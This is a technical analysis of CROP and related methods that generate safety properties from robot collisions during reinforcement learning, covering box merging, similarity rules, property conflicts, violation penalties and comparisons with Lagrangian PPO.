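The argument does not apply to the goal inputs, where a lower value is no more dangerous than a higher one. If the robot turns away from a wall with the goal at a heading of 0.3, the box covers headings from 0.25 to 0.3. In the mirror image, the heading is −0.3 and the box covers −0.35 to −0.3, whereas the mirrored box would cover −0.3 to −0.25. CROP thus derives different properties from two mirrored collisions. For an input such as speed, the interval extends in the wrong direction, because lower speeds are safer.

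The one-sided interval also puts the recorded state at a corner of its box. Suppose the robot returns to almost the same position, and noise shifts each of its seven inputs slightly up or down with equal probability. The new state lies in the box only if all seven inputs shift down, a chance of one in 128. CROP's experiments used 21 lasers and two goal inputs, which reduces the chance to about one in 8 million. This matters a great deal if the robot is supposed to recognise a dangerous state when it returns to one, but little when a program samples states from the box to estimate a violation rate.

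Marzari and colleagues set $\varepsilon$ to an "arbitrarily small value", which requires no knowledge of the robot, and rely on merging to enlarge the boxes. But a very small $\varepsilon$ gives the training algorithm little more information than the cost signal already does. A large $\varepsilon$ adds states from which the robot has never collided, and if those states are safe, the property forbids a harmless action.

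The same $\varepsilon$ also corresponds to different physical amounts for different inputs. A value of 0.05 is 17.5 cm for a laser with a range of 3.5 m, and 9 degrees for a heading scale that covers a full circle. Marchesini and colleagues tested whether this matters by comparing two versions of their method. One used the same $\varepsilon$ for every input, and the other chose a separate interval for each input and left the goal unrestricted. The second version performed better, although the first still beat a plain penalty for collisions. An engineer can therefore improve generated boxes considerably just by stating which inputs are unrelated to obstacles. This requires some knowledge of the task, but much less than writing a complete property.

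### Several unsafe actions

Each generated property forbids only the action that the robot tried. In a corner with walls in front and on the left, driving forward and turning left while moving may both end in a collision. If the robot hits the front wall, CROP forbids "forward", and a controller that always turns left there satisfies the property. CROP forbids turning left only after the robot hits the left wall too.

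Marchesini and colleagues name this as a limitation of their generated property and keep the hand-written ones partly because of it. They also found that the average number of properties containing an unsafe state grew during training. They attribute the increase to rare situations in which the robot must avoid more than one action. If so, the problem becomes more important as the controller improves, because the remaining collisions are the complicated ones.

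After a collision, a program could restore the simulator to the previous state, run each of the other actions and record which ones also end in a collision. CROP's robot has six actions, so this would take five additional short simulations per collision. The results would also show whether the collision was already unavoidable. The simulator would need to support restoring an earlier state, and moving obstacles would have to behave the same way each time.

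### What the cost signal misses

CROP can only generate properties for events that trigger the cost signal, which in the navigation tasks are collisions. It generates no property against passing within a centimetre of a person at high speed, or against driving towards a staircase if the simulator contains no staircases. An engineer who writes properties by hand can cover both hazards if the robot's sensors detect them.

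Conversely, the cost signal sometimes registers a danger that the controller's inputs do not show. If the robot drives into a table leg between two laser beams, all five readings may indicate open floor, and CROP then forbids "forward" in a box of such readings. A controller trained with this property loses reward for driving across an empty room. An engineer can look for such mistakes by listing generated properties in which no laser reads less than, say, 0.2.

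### Failures that have to happen

Every generated property requires at least one failure. Failures do little harm in simulation. The simulated robots in these experiments could drive through obstacles, and the episode continued after a collision, so a single episode could supply many properties. Marzari and colleagues transferred the controllers to a real robot, a TurtleBot3, only after training.

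On a real machine, a collision can damage the robot or injure someone. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025) write in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that the unsafe actions reinforcement learning has to take, especially during exploration, are an obstacle to its use in safety-critical systems. CROP may reduce the number of failures, since each one provides information about a whole region, but it cannot eliminate them.

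An engineer could trigger the cost signal earlier, for instance when an emergency stop intervenes just before contact, so that the robot survives its failures. But someone has to decide when the emergency stop should intervene, and that requires knowing the same stopping distance as writing the property by hand.

### Failures compared with counterexamples

A verifier can find bad decisions before any collision happens, even in states that the robot would reach only once in millions of episodes. Training is unlikely to produce failures from such states.

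However, a counterexample may be a state that never occurs. In the five-laser property as Marzari and colleagues wrote it in 2023, the goal distance ranges from −1 to 1. Marzari later restricted it to values above 0. If the input is a plain distance, half of the original box was impossible, and a counterexample from that half would be irrelevant to the robot's behaviour. Even with the narrower range, a verifier can combine laser readings that no arrangement of obstacles in the arena would produce.

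This question does not arise for a failure from training, because the robot has been in that state. But this shows only that the state can occur in the simulator. Suppose a robot drives through a simulated obstacle 40 cm wide at 4 cm per decision, and the simulator reports a collision at every step. CROP then generates about ten properties, most of them from positions inside the obstacle, where no real robot could be. A program could avoid this by recording only the first step of each collision.

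A verifier also needs a property before it can start, so it can show that a controller handles a known danger badly but cannot discover a new kind of danger. A collision can reveal a new kind because nobody has to describe it in advance. But some failures never trigger the cost signal. In an example from Marzari, a robot normally reached its goal, but a verifier found a state from which it alternated endlessly between actions. Adding an obstacle changed the readings and let the robot escape. The robot never collided, so CROP would not have generated a property from this failure.

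The two methods work well together. An engineer can test a counterexample by placing simulated obstacles at the distances given by its laser readings and running the controller. If the robot collides, the state is dangerous and the generation step can build a box from it. If no arrangement of obstacles produces the readings, the engineer can narrow the precondition.

### Why CROP empties its collection

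CROP deletes all its properties at the start of every episode because the collection would otherwise keep growing in tasks with many collisions, and the violation rate would take longer and longer to estimate. Marzari and colleagues sample 10,000 states from each property's box. They equate a difference of 5.87 percentage points in the violation rate with 11,740 violations, which implies about 200,000 samples, or 20 boxes. If a robot collided five times per episode for 2,000 episodes and CROP kept every box, it would have 10,000 boxes and need 100 million samples for each estimate.

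The deleted properties are still valid, because they describe what happens when the robot performs an action near an obstacle, and this does not change as the controller learns. If the controller later returns to an old mistake, no property from earlier episodes can penalise it, so the robot has to collide again before a new property can. Deleting properties therefore protects less against forgetting than keeping them permanently would.

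The reset also limits how much merging can correct a poor choice of $\varepsilon$. CROP can combine two boxes only if both collisions happen in the same episode. As the controller improves and collisions become rare, more of the boxes keep their initial size until CROP deletes them.

The most serious loss is that only the properties from the last episode remain when training ends, and there are none if the robot avoided all collisions in that episode. Marzari and colleagues verified their finished controllers with five hand-written properties. CROP as published therefore generates properties for training, but not a specification that an engineer could use to check or supervise the finished controller.

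Storing the properties would be easy. With 23 inputs, a box consists of 46 bounds and one action, so 10,000 boxes take up about 4 megabytes. Only the sampling takes much computation, and a program could limit it by drawing a few boxes from the archive for each estimate. An engineer would then have a record of every collision in training, though many of the boxes would describe nearly the same situation.

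## Detecting and merging redundant properties

Checking a single controller against an archive of 10,000 boxes takes 10,000 verifier runs, and no engineer will read all the boxes. Whether a program can safely drop or combine some properties depends on how they relate to one another, which it can determine for boxes by comparing interval bounds.

### Four relations

Suppose property $P$ forbids an action when every input $i$ lies in $[l_i, u_i]$, and property $Q$ forbids an action when every input $i$ lies in $[l'_i, u'_i]$.

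| Relation | Forbidden action | Test, for every input $i$ |
|---|---|---|
| $P$ implies $Q$ | the same | $l_i \le l'_i$ and $u'_i \le u_i$ |
| $P$ and $Q$ overlap | any | $\max(l_i, l'_i) \le \min(u_i, u'_i)$ |
| $P$ and $Q$ are similar | the same | the intervals are at most $\beta$ apart |
| Properties conflict | every action, one property for each | the highest lower bound is at most the lowest upper bound |

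If $P$ implies $Q$, every controller that satisfies $P$ also satisfies $Q$. *Improving Policy Optimization via ε-Retrain* (Marzari, Liu and colleagues, 2024) happens to contain an example. ε-retrain, a method related to CROP, restarts training episodes in regions where the controller has failed. The paper's example region has the same five laser intervals as the hand-written property, but limits the other two inputs to [0.95, 1], while the hand-written property allows [−1, 1]. The hand-written property's box contains the whole region, so a property that forbids "forward" in this region adds nothing to the hand-written one.

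Of the four relations, only implication lets a program delete a property without loss, and even this deletion can change a reported average. Suppose a controller violates the large property in 2% of its box and the small one everywhere in its box. The average violation rate is 51% with both properties and 2% with only the large one. An engineer may want to keep an implied property as a test case because it shows where the failures are concentrated.

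A property is not redundant just because it overlaps another. The hand-written box covers only about 5% of the box generated from the collision at $s'$, so deleting the generated property would permit "forward" in the other 95%.

Two properties are similar if they are judged to describe the same kind of danger. Similarity has no fixed definition, and someone has to choose the threshold $\beta$. A program can use similarity to decide which properties to merge, but deleting one of two similar properties would usually leave part of that property's box uncovered.

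### Conflicts

Properties conflict if they forbid every action in some state. Two properties can conflict only when the controller has two actions. The five-laser robot has three actions, so a conflict requires one property against "forward", one against "left" and one against "right". This is easy to test because intervals that overlap pairwise all share a point. A program can therefore look for three such properties whose boxes overlap pairwise.

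The hand-written properties conflict in this way in a dead end, where together they leave the robot no action. If each restricts only one input ($x_2$, $x_1$ and $x_3$ respectively) to [0, 0.05], their boxes overlap, because boxes that restrict different inputs always do. The three properties then conflict wherever all three laser readings are at most 0.05, which is 1/8,000 of the state space.

Software engineers check written requirements for the same problem. FRET, the requirements tool from the space-debris project, can check whether requirements are realizable, meaning that some system could satisfy all of them whatever inputs it receives. For requirements about sequences of events this can be a hard search. For box properties of single decisions, the interval test is enough, because a set without conflicts always has a controller that satisfies it. One such controller works as follows:

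1. For each box, it calculates the largest amount by which any input lies outside its interval. Inside the box, this is 0.
2. For each action, its output is the smallest of these amounts over all boxes that forbid the action, or 1 if there are none.
3. It chooses the action with the highest output.

A forbidden action has the output 0. If the properties do not conflict, at least one action is permitted and has a positive output, so the controller never chooses a forbidden one. Every step uses only subtraction, minimum and maximum, so a ReLU network can compute the outputs exactly. This network ignores the goal and would be useless for controlling a robot, but its existence proves that the properties do not contradict each other.

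### Why exact deletion removes so little

CROP's new boxes all have the same width $\varepsilon$ in every input, except where an interval is cut off at the end of a scale. A box fits inside another of the same size only if the two coincide. Two collisions with the same wall almost never produce identical readings, so one newly generated property very rarely implies another.

A property can also be redundant because several others together cover its box. For example, suppose three properties differ only in the front laser's interval, where the intervals are [0, 0.03], [0.02, 0.05] and [0.01, 0.04]. Neither of the first two contains the third, but together they cover it.

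With many inputs, several boxes together hardly ever cover another box. A copy of a box that is shifted in every input contains at most one of the original's corners. A box with seven inputs has 128 corners, so covering it takes at least 128 such copies. With CROP's 23 inputs, it takes about 8.4 million. Fewer are needed when the boxes agree exactly on some inputs, for instance when lasers detect nothing within range and all report 1.

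Checking whether a set of boxes covers another box is also hard in the worst case, for the same reason as verification. Each variable of a 3-SAT formula can be represented by an input between 0 and 1, with the lower half for false and the upper half for true. The clause "$p$ or not $q$ or $r$" fails in the box where $p$ and $r$ are in their lower halves and $q$ is in its upper half. The formula has no solution exactly when the boxes for its clauses together cover the whole input space.

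Solvers can handle many practical cases, but a shorter description is not always more useful. Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024) had an average of about 60,000 unsafe regions per controller. In their tests, using the solver Z3 to simplify overlapping regions into a formula was slower than working with the full list.

### CROP's similarity rule

Since exact deletion removes so little, CROP merges properties that are only similar. Its rule compares the intervals of two properties input by input. The gap between two intervals is

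$$g_i = \max(0,\ l'_i - u_i,\ l_i - u'_i),$$

which is 0 if they overlap and otherwise the distance between their nearest ends. Two properties differ if, for at least one input, both of the following hold:

- At least one of the two intervals lies entirely in a danger range $\psi$.
- The gap is greater than $\beta$.

CROP treats two properties as similar unless, for some input, one of their intervals lies in the danger range $\psi$ and the gap between the intervals exceeds a threshold $\beta$. Marzari and colleagues illustrate the rule with two situations in which driving forward ends in a collision, using $\psi = [0, 0.09]$ and $\beta = 0.1$. For the first laser, one interval lies in the danger range and the gap is 0.86, as it would be for [0.04, 0.09] and [0.95, 1], so CROP keeps the two properties apart.

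The danger range lets the rule ignore differences between distant obstacles. Suppose the robot hits a wall in front of it twice, once in a small room where a side laser reads 0.6 and once in a large room where it reads 0.95. These side readings are irrelevant to the collision. Neither interval lies in $\psi$, so the program can still merge the two properties despite this difference.

The same range does not indicate danger for the goal inputs, because a goal distance or heading between 0 and 0.09 means that the goal is close or almost straight ahead. The published formula still covers all inputs, although the examples omit the goal values for simplicity. A sensible implementation would apply the rule only to the laser inputs.

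ε-retrain uses a different rule, without a danger range. It takes the larger of the differences between the lower bounds and between the upper bounds, and this must be at most $\beta$ for every input. With $\beta = 0.1$, the two rules often disagree:

| Intervals | CROP | ε-retrain |
|---|---|---|
| [0.03, 0.08] and [0.15, 0.20] | similar (gap 0.07) | different (0.12) |
| [0.55, 0.60] and [0.90, 0.95] | similar (neither in $\psi$) | different (0.35) |
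| [0.04, 0.09] and [0.95, 1] | different (gap 0.86) | different (0.91) |
| [0.25, 0.70] and [0.40, 0.45] | similar (gap 0) | different (0.25) |

In the last row, the first interval contains the second, so ε-retrain can store a new region that lies inside an old one. A program can avoid this by testing whether one property implies the other before testing whether they are similar.

### What the printed algorithm does

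The pseudocode for CROP has a second error besides never storing a first property. It compares a new property only with stored ones whose box contains $s_{t-1}$, the state from which the new box is built. Both boxes therefore contain $s_{t-1}$, so their intervals overlap in every input and the gap is 0. Since 0 never exceeds $\beta$, the similarity rule can't separate any pair it is applied to.

Adding a first property by hand would not help much. The algorithm would merge a collision inside the stored box and ignore one outside it, so the number of properties would never grow. In the experiments, however, many properties were in use, and their number tended to increase towards the end of training.

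The example of a merge in the same paper also contradicts the pseudocode. The merged box has the interval [0.75, 0.9] for one outermost laser and [0.25, 0.7] for the other. If both original boxes came straight from collisions, all their intervals had width $\varepsilon$, which was at most 0.15 because the first merged interval is only that wide. Two overlapping intervals of this width can span at most 0.3, but the second merged interval spans 0.45, so the original intervals for that laser were at least 0.15 apart. The program would therefore never have compared these two properties under the printed condition. Under the similarity rule alone, they can be merged because neither interval lies in the danger range.

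The later pseudocode for ε-retrain is closer to what CROP probably did. It stores the first region and compares each new one with the entire collection. *Enhancing Safety and Explainability of Reinforcement Learning Agents for Environmental Monitoring Tasks*, by Marzari, Trotti and colleagues (2025), treats CROP's properties and ε-retrain's regions as the same thing. Adapted to properties, the procedure is:

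1. Build a new property from the collision.
2. Compare it with every stored property that forbids the same action.
3. If one of them is similar, replace it with the merged property.
4. Otherwise, add the new property to the collection.

The condition about $s_{t-1}$ may have been copied by mistake from a different step. According to the 2025 overview, the companion method estimates violations only in properties that contain the unsafe state, and the condition fits that step well.

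ε-retrain's pseudocode needs two changes before it can serve this purpose. It adds the merged region without removing the old one, so unless the merging function does this itself, the collection grows with every collision. Its regions also have no forbidden action. That is fine for choosing where to restart an episode, but a program that merges properties has to compare the actions too.

### The cost of a bounding box

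Both methods merge two boxes by taking the lower of the two lower bounds and the higher of the two upper bounds in each input:

$$[\min(l_i, l'_i),\ \max(u_i, u'_i)].$$

Merging two properties replaces their input regions with the bounding box, the smallest box that contains both. A proof of the merged property therefore also proves the two originals. But the bounding box usually contains states that were in neither region, and with many inputs these states can make up almost all of it.

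Suppose two boxes have sides of 0.05, and one is shifted by 0.1 in every input. With $\beta = 0.1$, both similarity rules allow the merge. The bounding box has sides of 0.15, so with $n$ inputs the two boxes fill

$$\frac{2 \cdot 0.05^n}{0.15^n} = \frac{2}{3^n}$$

of its volume. For two inputs this is 2/9, or 22%. For the robot's seven inputs it is 0.09%, and for 23 inputs about 2 parts in $10^{11}$.

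How much of the bounding box the two boxes fill depends on the number of inputs in which they differ. If the shift affects only one of the 23 inputs, they still fill two thirds of it. Even a shift of 0.01, which is 3.5 cm for a laser with a range of 3.5 m, reduces this to about 3% when it affects all 23 inputs.

This can make a sampled violation rate misleading. Suppose the controller chooses the forbidden action everywhere in the two original boxes but nowhere else. Before the merge, its violation rate is 100% for both properties. Afterwards it is about 2 parts in $10^{11}$, and 10,000 samples have about a one in 5 million chance of hitting either box, so the estimate will almost certainly be 0. The effect is rarely this extreme, because a real controller would probably also fail in some of the states between the boxes. Even then, nearly all the samples come from states in which no collision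 has occurred.

### When the added states are dangerous too

Merging two boxes is safe if the forbidden action is also dangerous in the added states. This is certain if both boxes lie in a larger box where the action is always dangerous, because their bounding box, the smallest box that contains both, must then lie in it too. For example, if "forward" always causes a collision when the front laser reads at most 0.05, any two boxes with front readings up to 0.05 can be merged safely, no matter how much their other inputs differ.

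The merge in the CROP paper is of this kind. In the merged box, the two outermost laser readings vary a great deal, but the front laser reads at most 0.06 and one of its neighbours at most 0.07, so every state has a close obstacle in front of the robot.

Merging also corrects a weakness of generated properties, which is that each covers too narrow a range of goal inputs. Suppose the robot hits the same wall twice, once with the goal at a distance of 0.1 and a heading of −0.8, and once at 0.9 and 0.8. The bounding box covers distances in [0.05, 0.9] and headings in [−0.85, 0.8]. This is 35% of the possible goal positions, while each original box covers one in 1,600. Most of the merged box consists of states that neither original box covered, but including them is reasonable because a wall is just as dangerous wherever the goal is.

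Merging can forbid safe actions when the two collisions have different causes. Suppose the robot drives forward and clips a post on its left, with $x_1 = 0.05$ and $x_3 = 0.95$. Later it clips a post on its right, with the two readings swapped. The front laser reads 0.6 both times. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the bounding box has the interval [0, 0.95] for both $x_1$ and $x_3$, so it includes states where both read 0.9. No obstacle is near the robot in these states, but the merged property forbids driving forward.

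CROP's rule prevents this particular merge. For $x_1$, the first interval lies in the danger range, and it is 0.85 away from the second.

An unnecessary prohibition can also create a conflict. In a narrow corridor, properties may already forbid turning left and turning right. If a merged property also forbids "forward", the robot has no permitted action, even though it could have driven forward safely. A program can test for new conflicts after each merge and undo the merge if it finds one.

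Marzari and colleagues acknowledge in the ε-retrain paper that states near a failure are not always dangerous. They give the example of power grids, where a small change in the state can have a very different effect, and there they use the exact values of the failed state instead of intervals. Merging two such points into a bounding box would bring back the assumption that nearby states are dangerous, because the box includes everything between them.

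### Why the order of collisions matters

Similarity is not transitive, so $A$ and $C$ can be different even if $A$ is similar to $B$ and $B$ to $C$. For example, we can add a third collision to the two with posts. In this one, the robot drives into a table leg between two laser beams while $x_1$ and $x_3$ both read 0.15. The front laser again reads 0.6, and all other inputs are the same.

| Collision | $x_1$ | $x_3$ |
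|---|---|---|
| $A$: post on the left | [0, 0.05] | [0.90, 0.95] |
| $B$: table leg between beams | [0.10, 0.15] | [0.10, 0.15] |
| $C$: post on the right | [0.90, 0.95] | [0, 0.05] |

$A$ and $B$ are similar under CROP's rule because their intervals for $x_1$ are only 0.05 apart and neither of their intervals for $x_3$ lies in the danger range. By symmetry, $B$ and $C$ are also similar, but $A$ and $C$ are different.

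If the collisions happen in the order $A$, $B$, $C$, the program first merges $A$ and $B$ into a box with [0, 0.15] for $x_1$ and [0.10, 0.95] for $x_3$, then compares this box with $C$. For $x_1$, neither interval lies in the danger range any more, because [0, 0.15] is too wide. For $x_3$, the gap is 0.05. The program therefore merges all three and forbids "forward" on open floor, which the rule prevented when the program compared $A$ with $C$.

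If the order is $A$, $C$, $B$, the program stores $A$ and $C$ separately. When $B$ arrives, the program merges it with the first similar property it finds and keeps the other separate. Neither of the two resulting properties covers open floor. In four of the six possible orders, $B$ is not last, and the program ends with the single large box.

Repeating the comparison after each merge would give the same outcome for every order, but that outcome would be the large box. A better fix is to apply the danger condition to any interval that overlaps $\psi$, not only to those entirely inside it. The merged interval [0, 0.15] would then still count as dangerous, and its gap of 0.75 to $C$ would keep the properties separate.

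The rule in ε-retrain isn't transitive either. Of the intervals [0, 0.05], [0.08, 0.13] and [0.16, 0.21], each differs from the next by 0.08 and can merge with it, but the first and last differ by 0.16 and can't merge. If the program processes them in this order, it ends up with [0, 0.13] and [0.16, 0.21]. In the reverse order, it ends up with [0.08, 0.21] and [0, 0.05]. A reading of 0.15 falls in a region only with the reverse order.

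However, chains are much less harmful here. A new region has a fixed width $\omega$ in every input, and a similar old region can extend at most $\beta$ beyond it on either side. A merged interval is therefore never wider than $\omega + 2\beta$, or 0.25 with $\omega = 0.05$ and $\beta = 0.1$. CROP's rule does not limit the width of merged intervals. The drawback is that ε-retrain merges two collisions with the same wall only if the goal was in nearly the same place both times.

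### Keeping the boxes and grouping them

According to the ε-retrain paper, merging is meant to keep the collection small and to stop frequent failures from crowding out rare ones when a program picks a region at random. If a robot has hit a wall 40 times and a pole once, a program that picks from the unmerged list chooses the pole's region once in 41 picks on average. If merging leaves one region for each obstacle, the program chooses the pole's region half the time.

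Removing overlaps would not achieve the second purpose. Two boxes with sides of 0.05 that are offset from each other by 0.01 in all 23 inputs share only $0.8^{23}$, or 0.6%, of their volume, so the 40 boxes for the wall may describe almost the same situation but have hardly any states in common.

A program can instead group similar boxes without merging them. To draw a state, it picks a group, then a box from that group, then a state from that box. This gives the wall and the pole equal weight, and every state lies in a box that came from an actual collision. The number of samples can stay fixed however many boxes there are. Because boxes are easy to store, grouping is better for training than a bounding box whenever it is unclear whether the property should apply to the states the bounding box would add. However, grouping doesn't enlarge the boxes, so the goal inputs have to be widened separately.

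If the program forms the groups from the whole archive at once, it can require every pair of boxes in a group to be similar. The table-leg collision could then join either post's group but could not merge the two groups. The order of the collisions would matter only for breaking such ties. SpecTRA's grouping adds states because it draws a bounding box around each group.

Separate boxes are less practical for verification because each one needs its own run. Marzari and colleagues' ε-ProVe also returns a list of boxes, but it cuts them from one larger box, so they are disjoint and a program can add up their volumes. Making the boxes in an archive of collisions disjoint would lengthen the archive. If two overlapping boxes of equal size are shifted relative to each other in all 23 inputs, removing the shared part from one leaves a shape that must be cut into up to 23 smaller boxes.

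An engineer can therefore use bounding boxes to get a short list of properties for the verifier and keep the original boxes as a reference. If the verifier proves a merged property, all the original properties in it also hold. If it finds a counterexample, the program checks whether that state lies in one of the original boxes. If it does, the controller has failed near a recorded collision. Otherwise, the merge added the state, which may be harmless, and someone has to examine it. For a shield, such additions mainly cause extra calls, so Corsi and colleagues could accept them when they clustered their regions.

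A simulator can help decide doubtful merges, and ε-retrain already requires one that can restart the robot in a chosen state. Before accepting a merge, a program could place the robot at random positions between the two recorded collisions, keep the positions whose readings fall in the added part of the box, and carry out the forbidden action at each. If all of 59 such trials end in a collision, the action is dangerous in at least 95% of these positions, with 95% confidence. In the example with the two posts, the robot would drive forward between them without hitting anything, so the program would keep the properties separate.

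## Penalising violations during training

Sampling can estimate a violation rate in a fraction of a second, so a program can repeat the estimate thousands of times during training. If the program subtracts the rate from the reward, the penalty for a collision is larger when the controller would make the same choice in many nearby states. The companion paper by Marchesini and colleagues and the CROP paper by Marzari and colleagues both train robots this way. The companion paper uses hand-written properties plus one generated from each unsafe event, whereas CROP uses only generated properties.

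### From a box to a penalty

In the companion paper, the program calculates the penalty as follows:

1. Find the properties whose precondition contains the robot's current state.
2. Draw the same number of random states, say 10,000, from each of their boxes.
3. Run the network on all these states and count how often the forbidden action has the highest output.
4. Divide the count by the total number of samples and subtract the result from the reward.

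Suppose the five-laser robot drives forward at $s'$ and hits the wall. Both the hand-written property and the one generated from this collision contain $s'$. If the controller chooses "forward" in 2,000 of 10,000 samples from the hand-written box and 9,000 of 10,000 from the generated box, the violation rate is 11,000/20,000, or 0.55. A step that would have earned a reward of 0.04 then earns −0.51.

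The penalty is the average of each box's rate, so the generated box counts as much as the hand-written one, although it has only 1/2,000 of the volume. Averaging also lowers the penalty from 0.55 to 0.37 if a third property contains $s'$ and the controller satisfies it everywhere, even though the collision is the same.

CROP calculates the penalty only after a collision, and its pseudocode averages over all properties from the current episode. A robot that hits a post therefore also loses reward for its choices near a wall it hit earlier. The companion procedure can penalise a robot that hasn't hit anything if it is close enough to a wall to satisfy a precondition.

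### What training learns about unvisited states

A plain collision penalty subtracts a fixed amount, such as 1, whenever the cost signal is positive. The penalty for the collision at $s'$ is the same whether the controller would drive forward everywhere in the box or only at that point, so any effect on neighbouring states depends on how the network generalises.

Constrained training uses the same cost signal but sets a limit $d$ on the expected total cost $J_C$ while it maximises the expected total reward $J_R$:

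$$\max_\pi J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d .$$

Algorithms usually solve this in the form

$$\max_\pi \min_{\lambda \ge 0}\ J_R(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi) - d\big),$$

where $\lambda$ is called a Lagrange multiplier. It acts as the weight of a collision penalty, and the program adjusts it during training. If the robot exceeds the limit, $\lambda$ rises and each collision costs more. If the robot stays below the limit, $\lambda$ falls, possibly to zero, and the controller then has no incentive to avoid the remaining collisions. (Marzari prints the maximum and minimum the other way round in his thesis. Taken literally, that version looks for a controller with a low reward and a cost above the limit.)

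Both 2023 studies compare their penalty with Lagrangian PPO, which applies this method to PPO. Lagrangian PPO also learns a function that estimates the future cost from each state, so a collision counts against the steps that led up to it. Marchesini and colleagues argue that such estimates are poor because the robot has to visit many unsafe states before the algorithm has enough data.

An experiment in Marzari's thesis shows how far the safety learned in constrained training extends to the states a verifier checks. The controllers steer a simulated capsule endoscope through a colon, based on a 4 × 4 grid of brightness values from its camera. Four properties forbid steering towards a very bright side of the image, because a bright area indicates a nearby wall. Marzari verified the 300 best controllers from plain PPO and the 300 best from Lagrangian PPO. Both algorithms had a 100% success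 rate at reaching the end of the colon.

All 300 plain controllers broke the property for the upper side of the picture, compared with 221 of the 300 Lagrangian ones. That difference is far too large for chance, and Marzari suspects that the plain controllers rarely encountered the pictures this property covers in training. The figures for the other three properties were 246 against 198, 80 against 53, and 167 against 161. Constrained training helped, but only three Lagrangian controllers satisfied all four properties. No plain controller did, though this difference could easily be chance. If both methods were equally likely to produce such controllers, all three would come from the Lagrangian group about one time in eight.

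The violation penalty does use information about unvisited states, but it condenses the controller's choices in thousands of them into one number. If $\theta$ stands for the network's weights and $Z_\theta(s_t)$ for the penalty, the training objective is

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \big(r_t - Z_\theta(s_t)\big)\right].$$

The weights affect this sum by determining both what the robot does, and therefore which rewards it collects, and the value of $Z_\theta$. PPO treats every reward as a fixed number from the environment, so it adjusts the weights only for the first effect. It could not easily use the second, because a sampled count stays constant under tiny changes to the weights and then jumps when the network's action at one sampled state changes. The samples therefore influence how strongly training discourages what the robot did, but PPO does not correct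 the network at the sampled states.

This matters most in the companion version, where the penalty for a given state is the same whether the robot turns or drives on. As long as the network makes bad choices in the box, training discourages the robot from entering it and from staying there. In CROP, the penalty follows a collision, so it counts directly against the action that caused the collision.

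Both versions penalise rare mistakes only lightly. If the controller chooses the forbidden action in just 1% of the box, the penalty for a collision is 0.01 instead of 1. The penalty can even be zero after a collision, because PPO sometimes explores by picking a random action, while the violation rate depends only on the action with the highest output. Leaving random actions unpenalised is reasonable, but a rare mistake by the controller can still do serious damage. An engineer could subtract a small fixed amount for every collision in addition to the violation rate.

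### When a penalty changes the best policy

A penalty may leave the best policy unchanged. Suppose $\pi^*$ earns the highest expected reward and never incurs a penalty. If $Z(\pi)$ is the expected total penalty for a policy $\pi$, then for every $\pi$

$$J_R(\pi) - Z(\pi) \le J_R(\pi) \le J_R(\pi^*) = J_R(\pi^*) - Z(\pi^*),$$

so $\pi^*$ is still the best policy with the penalty. The same is true of a cost limit that $\pi^*$ already meets. The best policy can change only if every policy with the highest reward incurs a penalty or exceeds the limit.

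Marchesini and colleagues trained robots in two kinds of arena. In one, a collision ends the episode, so the robot loses all later rewards, which discourages collisions even without a penalty. In the other, the robot can drive through obstacles. The total reward for progress towards the goal is the same on any route, apart from discounting, so a detour mainly takes more time.

Suppose the robot reaches a goal, worth 1, about every 100 steps, and a detour takes 20 extra steps. The detour then loses about 0.2 in reward. If the direct route includes ten steps inside an obstacle, a plain penalty of 1 per step subtracts 10 from its reward. The violation penalty subtracts ten times the violation rate, which exceeds 0.2 once the rate is above 2%. A controller that regularly drives through obstacles will usually have a rate much higher than 2% in the boxes around its own collisions, so either penalty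 makes the detour the better choice. Marchesini and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the best policy changes in navigation tasks, because safe policies avoid obstacles.

A badly chosen box can change the best policy in undesirable ways. If merging creates a property that forbids driving forward between two posts, the robot loses reward for using a safe gap and may learn to go around the posts instead. Conflicting properties are also a problem. If three properties forbid the five-laser robot's three actions in the same box, the controller violates exactly one of them at every state, so the average violation rate in that box is always one third, and the robot can reduce the penalty only by staying out of the box.

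### The companion study

Marchesini and colleagues trained each method ten times in arenas of 4 by 4 metres, with fixed or moving obstacles. They then tested the best controller from each run in a new 6 by 6 metre arena that contained both kinds of obstacle. The robots could drive through the obstacles in this arena.

| Training method | Goals reached | Cost | Cost per goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO without a penalty | 10.0 ± 0.4 | 52.0 ± 4.8 | 5.2 |
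| PPO with a collision penalty | 6.4 ± 1.8 | 25.5 ± 8.3 | 4.0 |
| PPO with the violation penalty | 7.7 ± 0.2 | 17.9 ± 1.2 | 2.3 |
| Lagrangian PPO | 2.5 ± 0.3 | 18.2 ± 2.5 | 7.3 |

The violation penalty did better than the collision penalty on both measures, and its results varied much less between runs. Lagrangian PPO had almost the same cost but reached only a third as many goals. This comparison is weak evidence of how safe constrained training can be, because Marchesini and colleagues set its cost limit to the average cost of the robots trained with a collision penalty. Lagrangian PPO met the limit most of the time, but with moving obstacles it did not learn to navigate effectively.

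The verified violation rates are less clear-cut. In the arenas where robots could drive through obstacles, Marchesini and colleagues verified the finished controllers on the properties for driving forward, turning left and turning right. With moving obstacles, the three rates added up to 1.00 without a penalty, 0.44 with the collision penalty, 0.31 with the violation penalty and 0.37 for Lagrangian PPO. Most of the violation penalty's advantage over the collision penalty comes from the "forward" property, where the rate was 0.22 ± 0.15 with the violation penalty and 0.32 ± 0.23 with the collision penalty. Lagrangian PPO had the lowest rate on that property, 0.08.

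With fixed obstacles, the sums were 1.24, 1.21, 1.11 and 1.21 in the same order, although the three printed rates for Lagrangian PPO add up to 1.17. These differences mean little because individual rates vary by up to 0.35 between runs. The violation penalty may therefore have improved the robots' routes more than their choices across the whole box, which would fit how PPO uses the penalty.

Marchesini and colleagues also trained a simulated drone, using only generated properties, with the same settings as in the navigation task. They report that the violation penalty gave the best balance of reward and cost over ten runs. Lagrangian PPO did not reliably keep the cost below its limit of 20 and performed worse than both penalties. These results suggest that the method can work without hand-written properties, but the study includes no verification of the drone's controllers.

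### The CROP study

The robot in the CROP study has 21 lasers covering the full circle around it, and six actions: driving forward, turning left or right on the spot, turning left or right while driving, and standing still. Marzari and colleagues compared four training methods, with ten runs each, in two arenas, one with fixed obstacles and one with moving obstacles. The robot could drive through the obstacles in both arenas.

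After training, they verified all controllers on five hand-written properties. The table shows the sum of the five average violation rates:

| Training method | Moving obstacles | Fixed obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| CROP | 1.66 | 1.74 |
| Violation penalty with hand-written properties | 1.83 | 1.89 |
| Lagrangian PPO | 2.03 | 2.22 |
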